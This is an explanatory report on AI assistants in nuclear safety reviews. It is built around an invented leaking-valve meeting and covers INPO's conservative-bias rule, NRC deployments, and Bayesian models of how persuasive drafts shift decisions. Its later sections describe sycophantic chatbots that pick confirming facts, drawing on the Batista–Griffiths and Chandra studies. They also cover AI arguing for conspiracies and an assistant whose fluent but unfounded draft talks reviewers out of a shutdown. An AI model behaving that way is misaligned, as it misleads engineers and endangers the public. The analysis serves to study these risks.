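# Persuasive AI Assistants in Engineering Safety Reviews and Conservative Decision-Making

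## How safety reviews work and where AI assistants have entered them

A safety review is a meeting or procedure in which qualified people judge whether a design, change or operation is safe enough to proceed. Nuclear plants, chemical works, airlines and railways hold these reviews before they start up new equipment or alter existing equipment, and when managers want to keep running equipment that has worn out. Most of the work is done in writing. Engineers collect drawings, test results and records of past failures, write an analysis of what could go wrong, and submit it to colleagues who can approve it, send it back or reject it. Since about 2024, some of these engineers have used AI assistants, software that uses a large language model to answer questions, draft analyses or make arguments in ordinary prose.

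### A leaking valve

In an invented example, a nuclear plant is running at full power with a leaking valve. The valve keeps hot, high-pressure reactor water out of the thinner pipes of a backup cooling system. For months it leaked 1 litre a minute, and it now leaks 2. The operating licence allows 4. Repairing it would mean shutting down for five days, and the next planned shutdown is eight weeks away. The maintenance manager proposes to keep the plant running until then.

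Seven people meet to consider this, with the operations manager as chair. The others are the maintenance manager, the engineer responsible for the backup cooling system, a risk analyst, a licensing engineer, the shift manager, and an engineer from another department who has no stake in the outcome. Each has a packet with the leak readings, the valve's drawings and repair history, the licence limits, and reports of similar leaks at other plants. The system engineer's draft evaluation is on top. It argues for an answer in a few pages, and most of the group will read it first.

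The group advises the plant manager, who makes the decision, although the shift manager can shut the reactor down at any time without approval. Safety must be shown before an action proceeds, so the maintenance manager has to make the case for running, and nobody has to prove that the valve will fail. The minutes record the decision, the reasons, any objections, and conditions such as a leak reading every shift and a shutdown if the leak exceeds 3 litres a minute. An inspector will later judge the decision largely by that record.

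If the group also wants a workaround, such as a temporary drain line, a plant in the United States must make a second judgment within the first, about whether it needs the regulator's permission. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the self-assessment that a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, requires for changes to a plant or its procedures. If the change exceeds the rule's criteria, the owner has to apply for a licence amendment, which takes a great deal of time and effort.

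### The methods behind the papers

The draft evaluation is usually based on a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers have several standard methods for doing this.

In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, a team takes one section of the plant at a time and combines guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" with quantities such as flow or pressure. For each combination that makes sense, the team writes down causes, consequences, safeguards and anything that still needs doing. One row for the valve could look like this:

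| Section | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe between reactor loop and backup cooling pump | Reverse flow | Worn valve seat | Reactor water overloads the thinner pipe, which could burst | Second valve in the line; relief valve; pressure alarm | Read the leak every shift; shut down above 3 litres a minute |

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each component and the ways it can fail (a valve may stick open, stick shut, leak or break up) and trace what each failure does to the rest of the system. Many teams then rank the failures by scoring each one for severity, likelihood and ease of detection.

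STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as designed. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, then examine what happens if a control action is missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. For the valve, they might find that the alarm sounds too late for the operators to close off the line.

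Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often particular sequences of events occur. If a valve breaks open once in 1,000 years of operation, the relief valve then fails one time in 100, and the operators fail to isolate the line one time in 10, the pipe bursts with a frequency of 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ per year. A full study adds up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences. The multiplication is valid only if the analyst estimates each probability assuming that the earlier barriers have failed.

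The calculated risk is less certain than it looks because it depends on someone's judgment that "once in 1,000 years" is the right failure rate for this worn valve. If the true rate is ten times higher, so is the risk. A HAZOP table also omits any hazard that nobody in the room thought of.

### What an assistant does, and how its prose can mislead

The simplest use of an assistant is search. The system engineer can ask in ordinary language for reports of leaks in valves of the same make. The assistant can also condense sixty pages of repair history into one, draft a first HAZOP table, or compare the draft evaluation with the licence and list what is missing. If asked whether the plant can safely run for eight more weeks, it will also give an answer with reasons. That judgment is harder to check than a search result, because a colleague has to redo much of the evaluation instead of just opening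 a document.

The proposed judgment will probably read well even if it is wrong. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and developers then adjust it further, in part by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. The resulting text resembles competent technical prose, with headings in the right order, the right vocabulary and a conclusion that follows from what precedes it. Neither stage of training checks statements about a particular valve against the valve itself. Fluency, meaning how smooth, complete and well organised a text seems, is therefore a poor guide to whether the text is right. Readers have some reason to rely on it, since a human engineer who writes a clear and complete evaluation has usually had to understand the system first.

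Developers of AI tools for nuclear work try to base the tools' answers on evidence through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software retrieves passages from a store of documents and then writes an answer from them, with citations. This reduces invention, but the software can still misread the passages. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) covers a trial of one such tool, Everstar's Gordian. A US Department of Energy spokesperson said that Gordian still needed work on telling a parameter's safety limits from its operational ranges, the band in which the plant normally runs. In the valve meeting, the sentence "the leak is within limits" would look equally sound, and have a citation, whether the tool had used the safety limit or the operational range.

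Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for evidence oneself, for example by not opening the page an assistant cites. Researchers distinguish two resulting errors. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose a valve of the same make once broke open without warning at another plant, but the assistant's search misses the report and nobody checks the database by hand. The group then never discusses the event. A commission error means following an aid's wrong advice despite contrary evidence at hand. Suppose the assistant's draft describes the leak as small and steady, but the readings in the same packet show that it doubled in the past two weeks. If the group approves the draft anyway and the leak doubles again in the next two weeks, it will reach the licence limit six weeks before the planned shutdown.

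### Document search in the plants

American nuclear power has the best documented deployments. The largest is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which Atomic Canyon opened to the US fleet in August 2026 after six months of pilots. Early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets the industry's own standards, as sponsor and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) as project manager. It also lists the Nuclear Energy Institute, the trade association, among the technical contributors. These organizations chose Atomic Canyon through a competitive solicitation, the company's chief executive told Axios (*The nuclear industry has a new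 AI tool*).

NIVA launched with two assistants. The Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry guidance and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events by meaning, so engineers do not have to guess the exact wording of another plant's report. Engineers can then ask questions about the results. Both assistants retrieve documents using models that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of the regulator's records.

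A third assistant, for troubleshooting, would do work much closer to that of the valve meeting. Austin describes its purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions", which would include a leaking valve. His March slides list the module for the second quarter of 2026. In August, World Nuclear News reported that it was still in development, with a pilot to follow later in the year.

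Other search tools came earlier. Atomic Canyon announced an installation at California's Diablo Canyon plant in November 2024, and Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* says the owner aimed to cut document retrieval from hours to seconds. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reports that some state lawmakers wanted further guardrails for any later uses there. Southern Nuclear's staff have built their own assistants on Microsoft's Copilot. In *AI at work*, Burkett (2025), the company's communications manager, counts more than 850 active Copilot users and calls the assistant for operating experience an integral part of the toolkit of teams that respond to equipment problems. Another Southern assistant goes beyond search and helps draft improvement plans.

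In 2026, nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools and most had accepted, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). These figures don't show how often anyone consults the tools in a safety review. According to the same article, NIVA and its competitor Nuclearn report to humans and stay well away from plant operations. This protects control of the reactor, but it protects a safety review much less, because the review consists of people reading documents, and these tools find, summarise and increasingly write documents.

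### Drafted judgments

Fewer tools propose the judgment itself, and several of the public examples are trials. Nuclearn sells some of the tools that do this most directly. Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* describes software that helps engineers write evaluations and assess whether a change requires the regulator's approval. The same question arose over the temporary drain line. Present tools are better suited to the early steps of that assessment, where an engineer decides whether the rule applies, than to the full evaluation, which draws on knowledge from outside the documents.

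The Gordian trial was larger in scale. From preliminary safety documents written by human experts, the tool produced a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day, a task that typically takes a team four to six weeks. Nuclear News reported that an expert who read the chapter judged it about what one would expect of a first issue. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Rear, Rizk and colleagues, 2026) starts from the complaint that the traditional way of preparing such documents is slow and poorly integrated across engineering disciplines, which helps explain the appeal of these tools.

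The Energy Department's nuclear office plans to have AI tools write the drafts and experts refine and review them. This is an AI-first review, in which people read the assistant's analysis before forming their own. In a human-first review, they record their own analysis before seeing the assistant's. An AI-first draft saves the most labour, and the expert reacts to a finished, fluent text instead of starting from a blank page.

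Less has been published about AI assistants in safety reviews outside nuclear power. Chemical, aviation and rail companies use the same kinds of hazard analysis, but accounts of assistants in their working reviews appear to be scarce. One trial comes from manufacturing, where people and machines share a workspace. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* presents two tools. One drafts candidate hazards for engineers to review, and the other supports a first rating of each hazard's severity, exposure, probability and avoidability. Those ratings determine how reliable a safety function has to be, so the second tool drafts a judgment that engineers would otherwise make in a workshop. Using the drafts took experts less effort than traditional workshops, but the drafts were less complete than the experts' own work.

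### The regulator's own use

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reviews what the plants and reactor developers submit, also uses AI assistants. Its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, launched in August 2025 and answers staff questions from NRC documents. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* lists four uses, two of them in service, and rules out AI as a substitute for professional judgment. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, told FedScoop that the four entries cover many smaller uses, most of them still pilots in March 2026 (*NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026). The NRC planned to extend AI during 2026 to licensing, inspections and acceptance reviews, in which staff decide whether an application is complete enough to examine.

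In June 2026 Sall said that AI was cutting months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). That may well be true, but reviews had started to speed up before the agency had these tools. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews, better management and changes in how the NRC's advisory committee takes part with saving up to eight months on construction permits. The NRC reports that it finished its review of Hermes 2, a pair of test reactors, in 10 months instead of the planned 14. It issued those permits in November 2024, nine months before SimplifAI existed.

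Tighter schedules and fewer staff also give the NRC more reason to rely on a good draft and less time to examine it closely. A presidential order of May 2025 set periods of 12 and 18 months for reviews. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) shows 357 departures and 72 hires in the first nine months of the fiscal year.

These figures don't show whether assistants changed any decisions. An assistant could make a review more cautious if its search turned up the broken valve at another plant that nobody in the room had heard of. The question is whether assistants, on balance, move groups away from the cautious choice. For that to happen at the valve meeting, the tool's output has to be wrong or favor continued operation, the system engineer has to accept it, and six colleagues have to raise no objection, although any one of them may know the fact that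 should have stopped it. Researchers have mostly studied tool output, individual judgment and group decisions separately, and no published study appears to have followed an assistant's error through a real safety review.

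## What nuclear guidance asks of decision-makers

At the valve meeting, the maintenance manager has to show that the plant can safely run for eight more weeks. For American plants, INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) states this rule most plainly. It briefly describes how people at a well-run plant think and behave, listing ten traits, such as a questioning attitude, divided into 40 attributes. The rule is in attribute DM.2, "Conservative Bias", which is two sentences long.

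In the first, INPO asks people to emphasise "prudent choices over those that are simply allowable". The leak is 2 litres a minute and the licence allows 4, so running is allowable. The licensing engineer, or an AI assistant that compares the draft evaluation with the licence, can confirm that quickly. To judge whether running is prudent, the group also has to ask why the leak doubled and what would happen if the valve broke.

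The second sentence sets the burden of proof by requiring people to determine that an action is safe "in order to proceed, rather than unsafe in order to stop". Under the examples in the NRC's 2014 *Safety Culture Common Language*, senior managers are to expect a shutdown when a procedure requires it, when the margin for safe operation has shrunk too far, or when the condition of the reactor is uncertain. A manager therefore can't argue in these cases that the shutdown is the proposed action and that its supporters must prove it safe.

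### The attributes that protect the rule

DM.2 does little good if the person with a doubt keeps quiet, or if nobody has the authority to act on it. Other attributes deal with both problems. Under QA.2, "Challenge the Unknown", people stop when conditions are uncertain and assess the risks before continuing. The NRC adds that staff should investigate an abnormal reading thoroughly and not automatically blame the instrument, so the system engineer can't dismiss the latest leak reading by writing that the flow meter is probably faulty.

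Under QA.3, individuals should challenge assumptions and offer opposing views when they believe something is wrong. Under WE.2, the organisation should encourage concerns and respect differing opinions, which makes such challenges easier. In the NRC's examples, leaders also have to seek out challenges. A chair can do this by asking each of the other six people what could make the draft wrong, but arguably not by asking "Any objections?" at the end of the hour.

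DM.3 requires "single-point accountability", meaning that one identifiable person answers for each nuclear safety decision. For the valve decision, that person is the plant manager. Without such a person, each of seven reviewers could assume that another had checked the failure history. INPO wrote the attribute more than a decade before plants installed AI assistants, but a plant manager who approves a decision based on an assistant's draft still answers for that decision.

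In one of its examples for DM.2, the NRC says that individuals should not "rationalize assumptions for the sake of completing a task". This is the most likely way for a group to break the rule without noticing. The planned shutdown is eight weeks away, and the group has a motive to assume that the leak is steady because that would make the date acceptable. If the system engineer asks an assistant to justify running until then, the assistant may well make the same assumption and present it in good technical prose.

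The NRC's staff present the common language as information, and it has no legal force because binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. But the NRC has been building parts of the language into its inspection programme for operating reactors, so a plant has practical reasons to take it seriously.

INPO describes traits and leaves the method to each plant. It states that shortfalls in the traits contribute significantly to plant events. That conclusion comes from reviewing past events, which can't show how many plants had the same shortfalls but no event. A list of attributes also can't show how often a group demands proof of safety when a shutdown would be expensive. A researcher would have to read the minutes or sit in the meetings to find that out.

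### How the wording developed

INPO published *Principles for Effective Operational Decision-Making* in December 2001. After workers discovered the damaged reactor head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, INPO and an industry advisory group wrote a broader document about safety culture, *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004). It refers readers to the 2001 principles and contains much of what later became DM.2. It distinguishes "allowable" choices from prudent ones, calls for conservative action when understanding is incomplete, warns against group-think, and states that "personnel do not proceed in the face of uncertainty".

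The 2004 text lacks the 2012 sentence about having to show that an action is safe. The omission matters because a manager who must not proceed in the face of uncertainty can still argue that the situation isn't uncertain, leaving colleagues to explain why it is. The 2012 wording puts the burden of proof on the manager.

By then the industry and the regulator were using different terms for the same ideas, which confused people at the plants. The NRC held four public workshops between December 2011 and January 2013 to agree on one vocabulary. The panel, drawn from the NRC, the industry and the public, started from nine traits in the NRC's 2011 policy statement on safety culture and added a tenth, decision-making, which it considered equally important. INPO published the result in December 2012, and in March 2014 the NRC published a version with examples for every attribute.

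### When the evidence settles nothing

The table shows what the group at the valve meeting would do given three possible sets of facts, both under DM.2 and under the opposite rule, where anyone who wants to stop must prove there is danger.

| What the group knows | Proof of safety needed to run | Proof of danger needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements show slow, even wear, and similar valves have leaked this way for years without breaking | Run | Run |
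| A scan shows a crack in the valve | Shut down | Shut down |
| The leak has doubled, nobody knows why, and one valve of the same make broke without warning | Shut down | Run |

The burden of proof decides the outcome only in the last row, where the facts prove neither safety nor danger. Many plant meetings are probably about cases like this, since clear cases seldom require a seven-person meeting.

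An assistant can therefore change the decision without arguing against caution. Suppose its draft attributes the doubled leak to ordinary wear of the valve seat. If the group accepts this explanation, it moves from the last row to the first and runs the plant believing it has followed DM.2. That would be fine if the repair history supported the explanation, but if the assistant merely produced a plausible cause, the group has been persuaded by fluent writing rather than proof. A search that finds the broken valve can instead move a group from the first row to the last.

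INPO and the NRC do not specify how much evidence is enough to show that an action is safe. A fixed standard would be hard to write for everything from a dripping valve to a new reactor design. Formal models can derive a threshold from how harmful each kind of error would be, but a group that applies DM.2 has to judge when the doubt is small enough. Persuasive writing can influence that judgment even when everyone in the group accepts the rule.

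### Pessimistic inputs, margins and precaution

Engineers also call a calculation "conservative" when they choose inputs that make the result look worse. *A Framework for an Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making Process* (2011), which an expert group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency, accepts such inputs when designers check that a plant can withstand a set list of accidents. For probabilistic risk assessment, it recommends best estimates, because the purpose is to show realistically where the risks lie.

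The earlier calculation for the valve, which put a burst pipe at 10⁻⁶ per year, shows why. If a cautious analyst makes each of its three numbers ten times worse, the result is 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ × 1 = 10⁻³ per year, a thousand times higher. If a colleague has used realistic numbers for a different pipe and arrived at 10⁻⁵, the valve will look a hundred times more dangerous than that pipe when it is realistically ten times less dangerous, and the plant would spend its money in the wrong place.

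A group can require proof of safety before it proceeds, or let the plant run until someone proves danger, whether its numbers are realistic or pessimistic. The NRC mixes the burden of proof with the choice of numbers in one of its examples for DM.2, where managers use conservative assumptions to decide whether unscheduled work is safe. Such assumptions make sense for a quick decision about one job, when nobody has time for a full risk study, but much less sense when a plant has to rank many risks.

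A safety margin is the distance between the conditions in which a plant normally operates and those that could cause harm. If calculations show that the thinner pipe is in danger above 10 litres a minute, a licence limit of 4 litres a minute leaves a margin of 6. The maintenance manager may cite this margin as a reason to run the plant. That is a fair argument if the concern is a slowly growing leak, but a weak one if the pipe could break suddenly, because a break would use up the whole margin at once. DM.2 applies to the decision whether to rely on the margin at all.

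The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. INPO's rule establishes who must prove what, which Principle 15 does not. It also applies to particular actions at a plant that usually has a known protective option, shutting down the reactor.

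### Risk-informed decisions

In risk-informed decision-making, calculated risk is one input among several. The process the IAEA group describes begins with the issue and the available options, which for the valve might include running for two weeks while the manufacturer studies the readings. The team then considers engineering standards, operating experience, the results of both kinds of safety analysis, staffing and management, security, radiation doses and cost. It weights each to suit the issue, reaches a tentative decision and checks it against all the safety requirements. After the decision takes effect, the plant monitors the results and makes corrections if necessary.

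The group also writes that there should be "no bias in the final decision", which seems to contradict an attribute called "Conservative Bias". A team can satisfy both by weighing the evidence impartially and then resolving any remaining doubt in favour of safety. The two conflict if the team exaggerates every piece of bad news beforehand, because it then applies the same caution twice, first to the evidence and again to the decision.

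A calculated risk number doesn't relieve anyone of the burden of proof. The IAEA group points out that existing analyses missed some serious events because analysts had failed to identify them or had thought them inconceivable. The IAEA's 2020 *Considerations on Performing Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making* also warns against treating calculated risk as the complete picture.

### The costs of caution

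Critics of excessive conservatism have a good case, and safety organisations make part of it themselves. A plant poses several risks to several groups of people, and the IAEA group notes that measures against one risk may raise another. An extra shutdown for the valve means another round of cooling, repair and restart, and errors can occur at each step. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor stops, so the plant still needs working cooling systems. A 1,000-megawatt plant that is off for five days also does not generate 120,000 megawatt-hours of electricity that it otherwise would have, and other power stations may have to replace it by burning gas or coal.

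Caution can also direct effort to the wrong risks. According to the IAEA, safety rules in the early decades of nuclear power focused mostly on worst-case events, which did not ensure a balanced approach. For example, the IAEA group reports that radiation exposure fell significantly when plants began to choose which parts to inspect according to risk. Some of the earlier inspections had apparently exposed workers to radiation for little benefit.

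These are good arguments against pessimistic calculations and rules that ignore risk, but they are weaker against DM.2. A group can count the dangers of a shutdown as part of the evidence, and if shutting down is more dangerous, the protective option is to keep running. Lost revenue is harder to include in this way. The IAEA group considers economic effects but gives them less weight than safety. It would have plants adopt a measure that reduces risk unless the effort is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

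### The licensing overhaul of 2026

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a federal rule based on the criticism of excess conservatism. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, runs to more than 550 pages and carries out part of the May 2025 presidential order that also set the deadlines for licensing reviews. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes 17 main provisions, from early construction work to emergency planning. The public could comment until the end of August. The NRC expected to post the final rule in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

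NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026) that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The agency argues that its regulations have not kept up with new reactor designs or the lessons of decades of operation. It estimates that the proposal would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year.

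Part of the change concerns which accidents designers must analyse, and how pessimistically. Draft guidance sorts accidents by how often the event that starts them occurs:

| Frequency of the starting event, per reactor per year | Analysis |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more (at least once in 10,000 years) | Traditional conservative methods |
| From 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁴ | Realistic assumptions and best estimates, with a check of the main uncertainties |
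| Below 10⁻⁶ (less than once in a million years) | None, unless another regulation requires it |

The thresholds are still somewhat cautious, because designers must use the upper end of the uncertainty range for each event's frequency. A poorly understood event is therefore more likely to fall into a stricter category.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of technical advisers, supports the overhaul in broad terms. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee agrees that small and advanced reactors pose different risks from the large water-cooled plants the old rules were written for. It encourages "justified reduction in the excessive conservatism" of prescriptive rules and notes that the proposal still requires several layers of protection and sufficient safety margins.

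In the same letter, the panel worries that so many rapid changes could contradict each other, and that removing prescriptive requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities. As an example, it cites the draft guidance's assumption that any design that complies with the existing regulations has enough layers of protection. That holds for large water-cooled reactors, whose operating history shaped those regulations, but the panel does not find it evident for reactors with new coolants and little operating history.

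Supporters of nuclear power also have reservations. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Judi Greenwald, president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, sees many potential benefits but asks for guardrails and much more openness, including publication of the commissioners' votes. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, is far harsher about the agency's current direction. In *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, Lyman (2026) uses the word "reckless" for a construction permit that the NRC issued ahead of schedule in November. He was criticizing that permit, not the July proposal, but his complaint that the agency is following orders to hurry applies to both.

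INPO's attributes were never regulations, so a new federal rule would leave them in place, but it could change what plants are legally expected to do beyond the minimum. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that a companion proposal would delete the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from the radiation protection rules and keep the dose limits. For radiation doses, that phrase is the legal counterpart of choosing the prudent option over the allowable one. A further proposal in September would reduce routine reporting and revise the rules for reporting defects and non-emergency events, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). If plants file fewer reports as a result, an assistant that searches for past valve failures may find fewer of them.

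The July provision most relevant to the valve meeting concerns 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that determines whether the temporary drain line needs the NRC's permission. Two of the rule's criteria allow only a minimal increase in accident frequency or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The NRC would let owners use calculated risk to show that a change meets these two criteria. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a change could increase the frequency of reactor core damage by at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or one additional event in two million years. A similar limit would apply to large, early releases of radioactive material, and the owner would also have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection.

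Suppose the risk analyst calculates that the drain line adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is within the limit. If the real failure rate is ten times higher than the analyst assumed, the line adds 2 × 10⁻⁶, four times the limit. The committee recognises that the quality of the risk study matters here, though it considers such studies much more mature than when owners first applied the rule. The owner would still have to justify the change. But when the calculated risk is within the limit and the change meets the other criteria, the plant's own reviewers would be the last people to examine the failure rate and the written argument for it before the work begins.

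## Formal models of how an assistant could change a decision

INPO and the NRC require proof of safety but don't specify how much proof is enough. A formal model expresses that threshold as a number, which can be used to calculate how convincing an assistant's draft must be to change the group's decision at the valve meeting. The calculations in this section are illustrative because their inputs are invented or assumed, but they show which quantities matter and how small a change in them can change the decision.

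### The stopping threshold

Let C be the cost of shutting down for five days, say $2 million, and L the loss from an accident, say $2 billion. Let p be the chance that running for eight more weeks causes the accident. Stopping costs $2 million whatever the valve does. Running costs nothing if the valve holds and $2 billion if it doesn't, which averages out at p × L. Running is therefore the cheaper choice only if

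p < C/L = $2 million / $2 billion = 0.001

In other words, those who want to run must make the group at least 99.9 percent sure that there will be no accident. (The risks in this example are far higher than the 10⁻⁶ per year calculated earlier, so that the decision is a close one.)

Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* describes the original form, by Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. At that probability, the odds of disease equal the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the benefit of treating a sick one. For the valve, the treatment is a shutdown. A needless shutdown wastes $2 million and a necessary one saves $1,998 million, so the threshold odds are 2 to 1,998, which is again a probability of 0.001.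 Thresholds vary widely with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

Suppose the group at the valve meeting puts the chance of an accident at 0.0015. Running would cost $3 million on average, so the group decides to stop. Then it reads a draft in which the assistant attributes the doubled leak to ordinary wear and argues that the plant can run. The group considers such a convincing argument twice as likely to appear if the plant is safe as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, this halves the odds of an accident, and p falls to about 0.00075. Running now seems to cost $1.5 million on average, so the group proceeds.

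Even a weak argument would have reversed the decision, since the group only had to consider it more than 1.5 times as likely in the safe case as in the unsafe one. The draft could also have reversed the decision without changing p. If it had put the cost of the shutdown at $4 million, the threshold would have doubled to 0.002, and a group with p at 0.0015 would have run the plant.

The rule leaves out the dangers of the shutdown itself. If those add a chance q of an equally bad accident, the threshold becomes C/L + q. The rule also treats a dollar of lost revenue the same as a dollar of accident damage. A plant that gives cost less weight than safety, as the IAEA group advises, would set its threshold below C/L.

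### When a good argument is no evidence

The factor of two in the example is a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if the plant is safe divided by the chance of seeing it if the plant is unsafe. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* combines the same two steps for doctors, who update the probability of disease after a test and then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. For a blood test, researchers can find the ratio by testing people who have the disease and people who don't. Nobody appears to have done the equivalent for an assistant's safety arguments.

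Researchers could measure the ratio by giving the assistant 100 cases in which running was safe and 100 in which it wasn't, and asking each time for a justification to run. If it wrote a convincing one for 90 of the safe cases and 45 of the unsafe ones, the ratio would be 2, and the group's update would be right. If it wrote a convincing one for 90 of each, the ratio would be 1 and the argument would not be evidence. In that case p should stay at 0.0015, and the group should still shut down, because running would mean accepting an average loss of $3 million to save $2 million.

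Facts inside the argument can still be evidence. A scan that shows slow, even wear should lower p, because a valve about to break would probably look different. The group makes a mistake when it also treats the argument's coherence as evidence, or doesn't ask how the assistant chose its facts.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a chatbot that chooses evidence based on the user's opinion. A person forms a hypothesis from some initial data and tells the chatbot, which replies with examples picked because they fit the hypothesis. The person takes the examples for independent evidence and updates correctly by Bayes' rule. The paper shows mathematically that beliefs averaged over many such people do not change, so the group learns nothing, but each person becomes more and more confident in their initial hypothesis, even without wishful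 thinking.

Suppose the system engineer thinks the valve has only ordinary wear and asks the assistant for similar cases. The assistant returns three genuine reports of valves that leaked slowly for years. The engineer becomes more confident, although the assistant would have found the same three reports if the valve had a crack.

Batista and Griffiths also tested the prediction on 557 people, using a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was "three even numbers". Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2", and an example like 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm it. GPT-5.1 gave participants further examples over two more rounds. When the model had no instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9 percent of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When it showed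 random even numbers instead, 29.5 percent found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people in the random group left without giving a final rating, but too few to explain a gap of that size. A five-minute number puzzle is very different from a safety review, where engineers know the subject and mistakes have consequences.

An assistant that cites only true facts can still mislead a perfectly rational user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a user exchanging 100 messages with a chatbot about a yes-or-no question. In some share of its replies, the chatbot picks the fact that best supports the user's latest opinion. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each setting and counted how often the user became 99 percent sure of the wrong answer. Chatbots that could only state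 true facts misled users less often than those that could invent them, but significantly more often than an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was chosen to please. Chandra and colleagues compare the truthful version to a tool with retrieval-augmented generation, the method that developers of nuclear assistants favour.

Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them were misled much less often, but some still were. Selected true facts misled them more often than fabricated claims did, probably because selection is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, an idea from economics in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

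In the valve example, suppose the assistant reassures the group every time the plant is safe and two-thirds of the time when it isn't. A reassuring draft has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of safety, which lowers p from 0.0015 to 0.001, where running and stopping have the same expected cost. The group would receive such a draft more than 99.9 percent of the time and, even knowing how the assistant behaves, would then have no financial reason to prefer the shutdown.

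It is uncertain how close real models come to a likelihood ratio of 1, but an experiment on conspiracy theories gives some indication. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue either for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. Nearly all of these theories were false. Arguments for them raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100, and arguments against lowered it by 12.9, so people could infer almost nothing about which side was right from how persuasive an argument was. When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate claims, the effects were 4.6 and 11.0 points. Changes in belief aren't likelihood ratios, and the participants were members of the public discussing conspiracies, not engineers reviewing leak readings. Still, the result suggests that instructing a model to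 be accurate can make its persuasiveness more informative, though not a reliable guide.

Good writing used to be better evidence of effort and knowledge, because it took both to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured the change on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for jobs with short written proposals. Before language models, a proposal closely tailored to the job predicted that the applicant would complete it successfully. Employers valued one standard deviation of extra tailoring as much as a $26 cut in price, on bids of $30 to $250. After the models spread, tailoring no longer predicted success among the people hired. An engineering evaluation may keep more of its value as evidence if the reviewers, who know the system engineer, ask questions that someone who merely pasted in a draft would struggle to answer.

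### Five reviewers and one draft

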